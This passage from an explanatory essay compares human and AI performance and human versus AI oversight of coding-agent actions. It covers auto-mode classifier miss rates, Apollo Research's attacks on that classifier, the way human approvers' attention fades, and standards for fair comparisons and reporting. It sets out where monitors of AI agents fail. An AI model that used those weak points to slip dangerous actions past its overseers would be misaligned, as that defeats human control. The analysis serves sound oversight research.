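The 17% is also uncertain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Employees had blocked these actions at the time or someone had flagged them later, so the set leaves out any danger that nobody noticed. The miss rate also varies by stage. The classifier's fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through, so the classifier does not achieve the 6.6% miss rate and the 0.4% false alarm rate together.

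A short test can overstate how well human overseers will perform. In the experiment with paid testers, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in each session but about 5% after 50 requests. A company that relied on the early figure would get less than a third of the protection it expected. A morning of training just before the test could widen the gap further if employees never repeat the training.

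Keeping some cases secret reduces the problem for AI overseers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. When Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, according to Anthropic. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks, although all of them were artificial.

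### Do people and AI do better together?

A company can use human and AI overseers together, but adding a person to an AI system often makes the result worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

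AI can improve people's scores even when the combination counts as a loss. If people score 60, AI scores 80 and the two together score 75, the combination does worse than AI alone, even though the people gained 15 points. Comparing the combination with whichever side scored higher also slightly favours that side, because luck may have raised its score.

The results varied with the task. MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' business school, reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions but showed promise in creative work. They also worked best where people did better than AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024), a discussion of the study for designers, points out that giving people the final decision lowered accuracy where they did worse than AI. This is bad news for human oversight, since approving an action is a decision and AI is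 already more accurate at many of the relevant tasks.

Simple arithmetic explains why a weaker judge can do harm. Let e be the AI system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the person wrongly changes. The person improves accuracy only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

The second expert in the earlier example of Professor Glotz failed this condition, correcting 40% of the formula's errors but wrongly changing 10% of its right answers. The formula was right 90% of the time, so c had to be more than 9 times w for the expert to help, and it was only 4 times w. If an AI system is right 99% of the time, c has to be more than 99 times w. A reviewer who helped with an older system may therefore do harm with a better one, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

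#### The case for AI acting alone

Claude Code's experiment provides some support for leaving people out of routine approvals. Blocking every command that either the tester or auto mode objected to would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, only 6 more than auto mode alone, and users would have had to answer every request. The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

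The case is weaker when some mistakes do far more harm than others. The formula counts every error equally, but an unnecessary block may waste a minute while a leaked password may cost a company millions. A second reviewer who raises many false alarms can still be worthwhile if a single catch prevents a disaster. But people who approve almost everything provide little protection, however high the stakes are.

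#### Changing how people and AI share the work

Poor results from one arrangement don't show that every arrangement fails. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that a more accurate AI system could make a team less effective, because people found its mistakes harder to predict. They also cite Chen and Chan's study of creative work, in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when a model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the draft for them. In a study by Woelfle and colleagues, people and AI together judged the quality of medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. Combining people and AI can therefore help with reviewing work, even though the average result for decisions is poor.

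Vaccaro and colleagues included no experiments published after June 2023, so their average may not hold for current models. Better models could make human–AI combinations more useful, but they could also leave people with fewer mistakes to correct. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) treat the structure of the collaboration as the key problem and set out a framework for finding when a team can do better than either member alone, but they do not provide a new average.

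Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to make team performance a main goal of AI evaluation. They propose quick tests of the AI alone to screen for basic abilities, tests with simulated users while developers improve a system, and tests with real people before release. For oversight, they suggest measuring how many errors people detect and how long they can stay attentive. A study of software tasks could compare a person alone, AI alone, the two working together live, and AI working first with a person checking later.

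Such tests are slow and expensive, and people's skill at working with AI varies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share the cost and use the full procedure only for systems close to release. They concede that simulated users probably show less fatigue and bias than real ones. This is a serious drawback for tests of oversight, because fatigue may be what makes human approval fail.

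Besides accuracy, their argument rests on a worry that testing AI against people encourages companies to replace workers, which could increase inequality and leave people with less power. Someone who shares these concerns might keep people involved even where they don't improve the score. But testing people and AI as a team can also show that a human check is useless, so people who favour AI acting alone have as much reason to want these tests.

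Companies already divide approvals between people and AI in ways that a simple comparison of the two wouldn't measure. When auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but personally reviews work that affects other teams. People then see fewer requests, and those are more likely to matter. The experiment's early and late results suggest that people would pay more attention to them, but its testers saw the ordinary stream of requests, so it can't show how many dangers people would catch when approvals are divided this way.

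## What counts as a fair comparison?

A comparison of people and AI is fair when the test conditions match the claim that someone draws from it. A psychologist who wants to know whether a model reasons like a person needs a different test from a company that wants software to approve code next month. Four standards cover most such claims:

| Standard | How testers treat the two sides | Claim it supports |
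|---|---|---|
| Identical conditions | Both get the same instructions, information, answer format and tools | One side does better under exactly these conditions |
| Equal cost or time | Both get the same money or the same hours | One side gives better results for that budget |
| Best-against-best | Each works in the way that suits it best, within a stated budget | Better working conditions would not reverse the result at that budget |
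| As-used | Each works as it does, or would, in practice | Switching from one to the other now would improve results |

In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl set out two conditions, the same data and fresh cases, which are a mild form of the first standard. These conditions do not specify how much time, help and practice each side gets.

### Why identical conditions can favour one side

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a clear version of the identical-conditions rule, in which people and AI systems should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and external tools. The people should be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The Google DeepMind framework divides human thinking into ten abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and shows where AI systems fall relative to the range of human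 scores on each.

Requiring the same tools for people and models prevents obvious unfairness, such as giving only the model a calculator. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a test that follows this rule, with tasks meant to be easy for people. The models had no tools, so people could use only pen and paper or a plain notepad, without a word counter or copy and paste. Four people tried each of 315 tasks and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers dropped every task that fewer than three of the four people solved, which partly explains why people were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 tasks in the final test. That selection suits a test of whether models can do what people find easy, but it also meant the human score could not fall below 75%, so the comparison was not neutral even with identical tools.

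The same condition can make different demands on people and models. Burnell and colleagues point out that a language model takes in text directly, while a person first has to see the letters and recognise the words. They describe the model's task as an easier version of reading.

An extreme case is next-token prediction, the task that language models train on. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people predict the next token in passages from the internet. A website showed them the right token after each guess. People were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, but still scored only 26% to 32%.

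The participants had not studied how GPT-2 divides words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this came from removing the awkward word pieces, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

In a second experiment, people chose from 11 fixed values to give the odds that one of two tokens was the right one. The researchers' earlier post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, acknowledges that this coarse scale may have lowered the human score and that some players found the scoring hard to understand. The researchers also rounded the models' answers to the same 11 values, which accounted for the scale but not for the players' confusion. In the post, people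 did worse on this measure than even a tiny two-layer model. The published paper claims only that they did worse than models such as GPT-2-large.

Tools can also make a comparison unfair. If a test of memory for historical events allows web searches, it measures skill at searching instead. Burnell and colleagues think testers have to decide which tools to allow for each test, but should always give people the tools the AI system is expected to use. The same tool can still help a person less than the model if the person is using it for the first time and the model has trained on it for months.

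Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing each ability in several formats, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower a score. This helps if one format hampers people and another hampers models, but not if all the formats share a handicap, such as having to read everything from a screen. The "species-fair" comparisons that Firestone calls for sometimes adapt the task to each side, even in research on how people and machines think, where identical conditions make the most sense.

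### Equal time is not equal cost

A tester who wants to give both sides equal resources must decide which resources to count. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which recommends ways to test AI agents in engineering work, warns that giving both sides equal hours does not give them equal budgets. A full count includes the number of workers, software licences, computing time, the text that models process, and people's attention. If an AI agent's work needs more human review, that review counts toward the agent's budget.

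In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave experts and models the same computing time and the same number of hours, but one expert's run cost as much as about 32 runs of Claude Opus 5.5. They suggest that spending as much on the model as on the experts could substantially improve its results. Matching time and matching spending are both fair ways to compare. An emergency department with only minutes to decide should care about time, while a charity that screens thousands of applications may care only about money.

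As-used and best-against-best comparisons can also give different results. Suppose a hospital's doctors rarely look things up because the computers are slow. Testing the doctors without references shows what the hospital would gain by buying an AI system, but not whether faster computers would achieve the same gain for less money. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives the related advice that testers should not switch off the existing method's ordinary tools to make a new method look better.

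### Does fairness matter if the AI's output is better?

A buyer may think the fairness of the comparison doesn't matter. A pocket calculator would do worse than a schoolchild if it had to read numbers from a blackboard, but that doesn't matter to an accountant who can key them in. Similarly, if an AI system reliably produces better results under the conditions in which the buyer will use it, the buyer has good reason to choose it, even if the comparison was unfair.

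This is correct for the task the test measured. A company that compresses text files by predicting the next token should use a language model, and it makes no difference that people had to learn an odd way of splitting words.

But few people want next-token predictions for their own sake. They are more likely to treat the result as a sign of how well models understand or write language, and for that purpose the human handicaps matter. The researchers note in their post that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 despite being worse at predicting tokens, so replacing writers with GPT-2 because of its prediction score would have led to worse writing.

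A buyer also needs to know what else the money could buy. If a $500 checklist would make the current staff as accurate as a $50,000 AI system, testing the staff without the checklist leads to a bad purchase, even though the test measured the right task.

### A procedure

The following steps apply to a best-against-best comparison. An as-used comparison leaves out step 4 and takes the conditions from ordinary work.

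1. State the claim, including the task, the people, the AI system and the result that would count against it.
2. Choose the standard that fits the claim.
3. Fix two budgets, one for each case and one for preparing each side.
4. Let an advocate for each side, someone who wants it to win, improve its conditions on practice cases.
5. Freeze the conditions by writing down the instructions, tools, time limits, pay and method of combining answers.
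6. Test both sides on the same fresh cases at the same time, so that neither has newer information.
7. Report each side's score at several levels of effort.
8. Estimate how much each side was still improving when its preparation ended.
9. State the range of true differences that remains, using the limits on each side's elicitation gap.

TasteVal comes close to a fair comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn even checked whether splitting the work between each model and a separate coding agent held the models back, and found no evidence that it did.

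### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a software company makes 1,000 code changes a month, and about 50 contain a serious fault. An engineer reviews every change before release, and the company is considering an AI reviewer.

The company claims that, with at most $30 to spend on reviewing each change, the AI reviewer would have a lower total cost than the engineers. An engineer costs $2 a minute, so $30 buys 15 minutes of an engineer's time. The total cost includes the review itself, $2,000 for each missed fault and $60 for each false alarm, which wastes half an hour of an engineer's time. The company chooses a best-against-best comparison because the claim is about what each side could do within the budget.

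Each advocate gets a week and a set of practice changes. The engineers usually spend five minutes on a change and catch 40% of the faults. With 15 minutes and a checklist they catch 66%, and shorter sessions raise that to 70%. The AI reviewer initially sees only the changed lines and catches 70%. It catches 79% when it can read the rest of the program and review each change three times, and clearer instructions bring it to 80%. An as-used comparison would have given the AI reviewer a 30-point lead, but better conditions for both sides reduce the lead to 10 points.

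The company freezes these conditions and tests both sides in the same week on 400 new changes. Another team has planted a fault in 100 of them. The engineers record provisional verdicts after 5 and 10 minutes, and the software saves the AI reviewer's results after 1, 3 and 10 passes. At every level of effort, the engineers wrongly flag 3% of the fault-free changes and the AI reviewer wrongly flags 10%.

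| Reviewer | Review cost per change | Faults caught | Total cost per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, 5 minutes | $10 | 45% | $66,700 |
| Engineer, 10 minutes | $20 | 58% | $63,700 |
| Engineer, 15 minutes | $30 | 70% | $61,700 |
| AI reviewer, 1 pass | $1 | 72% | $34,700 |
| AI reviewer, 3 passes | $3 | 80% | $28,700 |
| AI reviewer, 10 passes | $10 | 82% | $33,700 |

The test set contains far more faults than real work does, so the totals use the real rate of 50 faults in 1,000 changes. For engineers with 15 minutes, the calculation is:

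1,000 × $30 + 15 missed faults × $2,000 + 28.5 false alarms × $60 ≈ $61,700

The AI reviewer at its best setting costs $33,000 less than the engineers at theirs. Its cheaper reviews save $27,000 and catching more faults saves another $10,000, but its extra false alarms cost about $4,000.

The lead of 10 points in faults caught has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, because only 100 changes were faulty. The last round of practice also raised the engineers' score by 4 points and the AI reviewer's by 1, so neither side had clearly reached its limit. The company judges that more preparation could add at most 10 points for the engineers and 5 for the AI reviewer. The true lead is then between −11 and 26 points. Each point is worth $1,000, so the AI reviewer saves between $12,000 and $49,000 per 1,000 changes. (Random error in the false alarms would move these figures by about $2,000.)

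The company therefore can't say which side is better at finding faults, only that the AI reviewer is cheaper. The weakest part of the calculation is the 10-point limit for the engineers, which is a judgment, not a measurement. If the engineers' advocate could make a good case for 20, the smallest possible saving would be close to zero.

The answer changes for the company's payment system, where a missed fault costs $10,000. Each point is worth $5,000, and the result ranges from a loss of $32,000 to a saving of $153,000. The company might use both reviewers for this system. In the test, the AI reviewer caught 20 faults that the engineers missed, and the engineers caught 10 that it missed. If either could block a change, together they would miss 10% of the faults. The total cost would be about $90,400, compared with $108,700 for the AI reviewer alone. For ordinary changes, using both would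 cost about $50,400, far more than using the AI reviewer alone.

### What reporting standards would have caught

Readers can judge a comparison only if the researchers describe its conditions. VERSIO-AI, the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose for academic papers, has 13 items, and nearly all of them concern the AI side. They include the date of the test, the tools, the scaffold, the prompts and the number of runs. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to turn away any paper that fails one of three core items:

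- the exact version of the model
- a claim that fits the model, so that a test of a small, cheap one doesn't become a verdict on the best AI
- whether reasoning was on or off, if the model has such a setting

They estimate that meeting these three requirements would add about two sentences to a typical paper. The details are not settled, because a separate specification of the checklist lists the model version and the test date as the grounds for rejection instead.

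*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for AI companies' reports on chemical and biological dangers, covers the human side much better. Under the standard, companies should describe the participants, how much time they had and used, and what incentive they had to try hard. Companies should also report any problems, such as signs of poor motivation. The standard warns that a model can look more dangerous than it is when the people it is compared with were poorly elicited.

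| Problem | VERSIO-AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| A paper calls the model only "ChatGPT" | Item 1, model version | Model version |
| Readers can't tell whether reasoning was on | Item 7, reasoning mode | Elicitation methods |
| A test of one small model leads to a conclusion about "AI" | Items 5 and 13, scope of the claim | – |
| A human score comes without the number of participants | – | Human sample |
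| Readers can't tell how long people had or what they earned | – | Human test conditions |
| People took a harder version of the test than the model did | – | Differences between the two tests |

Item 6 of VERSIO-AI covers the presence, type and version of whatever researchers compare the model with, but no item covers the conditions in which people worked. A medical paper could satisfy the whole checklist without mentioning that its doctors had no reference materials. The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers these conditions for human baselines in general.

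The last problem in the table has occurred in practice. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on three models from spring 2025 against STREAM. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on one test, of practical virology, the experts had to find every correct answer to each question, while the model had to pick only one.

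This difference can be large. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, though the questions also differed slightly. The easier version also didn't show o3's improvement over the older o1, which scored 59% on it too but only 35% on the harder one. A reader who compared a model's score on the easier version with the experts' score on the harder one could therefore wrongly conclude that the model did better than the experts.

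None of the three reports fully described the models' elicitation, and none gave an example test question. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so they had not broken any agreed rule.

Both standards improve what researchers report without improving the tests themselves. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that a paper can satisfy the item on prompting with a bad prompt, as long as it describes the prompt. A reader who knows the subject may then notice the problem, but can't if the paper leaves the prompt out.

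### When is a cheap test enough?

Thorough elicitation is expensive, especially for people. TasteVal's 24 experts cost about $219,000, while the 42 runs of Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $12,000. Jaffe and Sherburn could compare 20 models with the same experts, which lowers the human cost to about $11,000 per model. Reusing a human baseline this way works as long as the tasks don't change, but the people's methods stay fixed while the models improve, as happened in ForecastBench.

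In the invented example, the final test takes 100 hours of the engineers' time, at a cost of $12,000. The AI reviewer's runs cost up to $4,000, and the two advocates' time costs $9,600. The total is up to $25,600, not counting the practice reviews or the work of planting the faults. That is a reasonable price for a decision that may save $33,000 a month, but it would make no sense for a team that makes 20 changes a month.

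Testers can often save money by preparing only one side, because if the unprepared side wins anyway, the result still holds. Suppose the company had prepared its engineers fully and used the AI reviewer without any tuning, at $1 per change. Even if the AI reviewer caught 70% of faults and raised false alarms on 15% of the sound changes, it would have cost about $39,600 per 1,000 changes, compared with $61,700 for the engineers. The company could have skipped the AI advocate's week and still reached the same decision about ordinary changes. If the engineers had won, the company would have had to pay for the tuning before it could reject the AI reviewer.

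A simple test can be enough to find a danger, but ruling one out takes much more work. If a model gives working instructions for a dangerous experiment in reply to a plain question, evaluators don't need a better prompt to know that it can.

Under STREAM, testers can leave out the human comparison when people's scores would be uninformative, for example because weaker models already score far above experts. Companies should then explain the omission and offer another point of comparison, such as a level of concern that a panel of specialists has agreed on.
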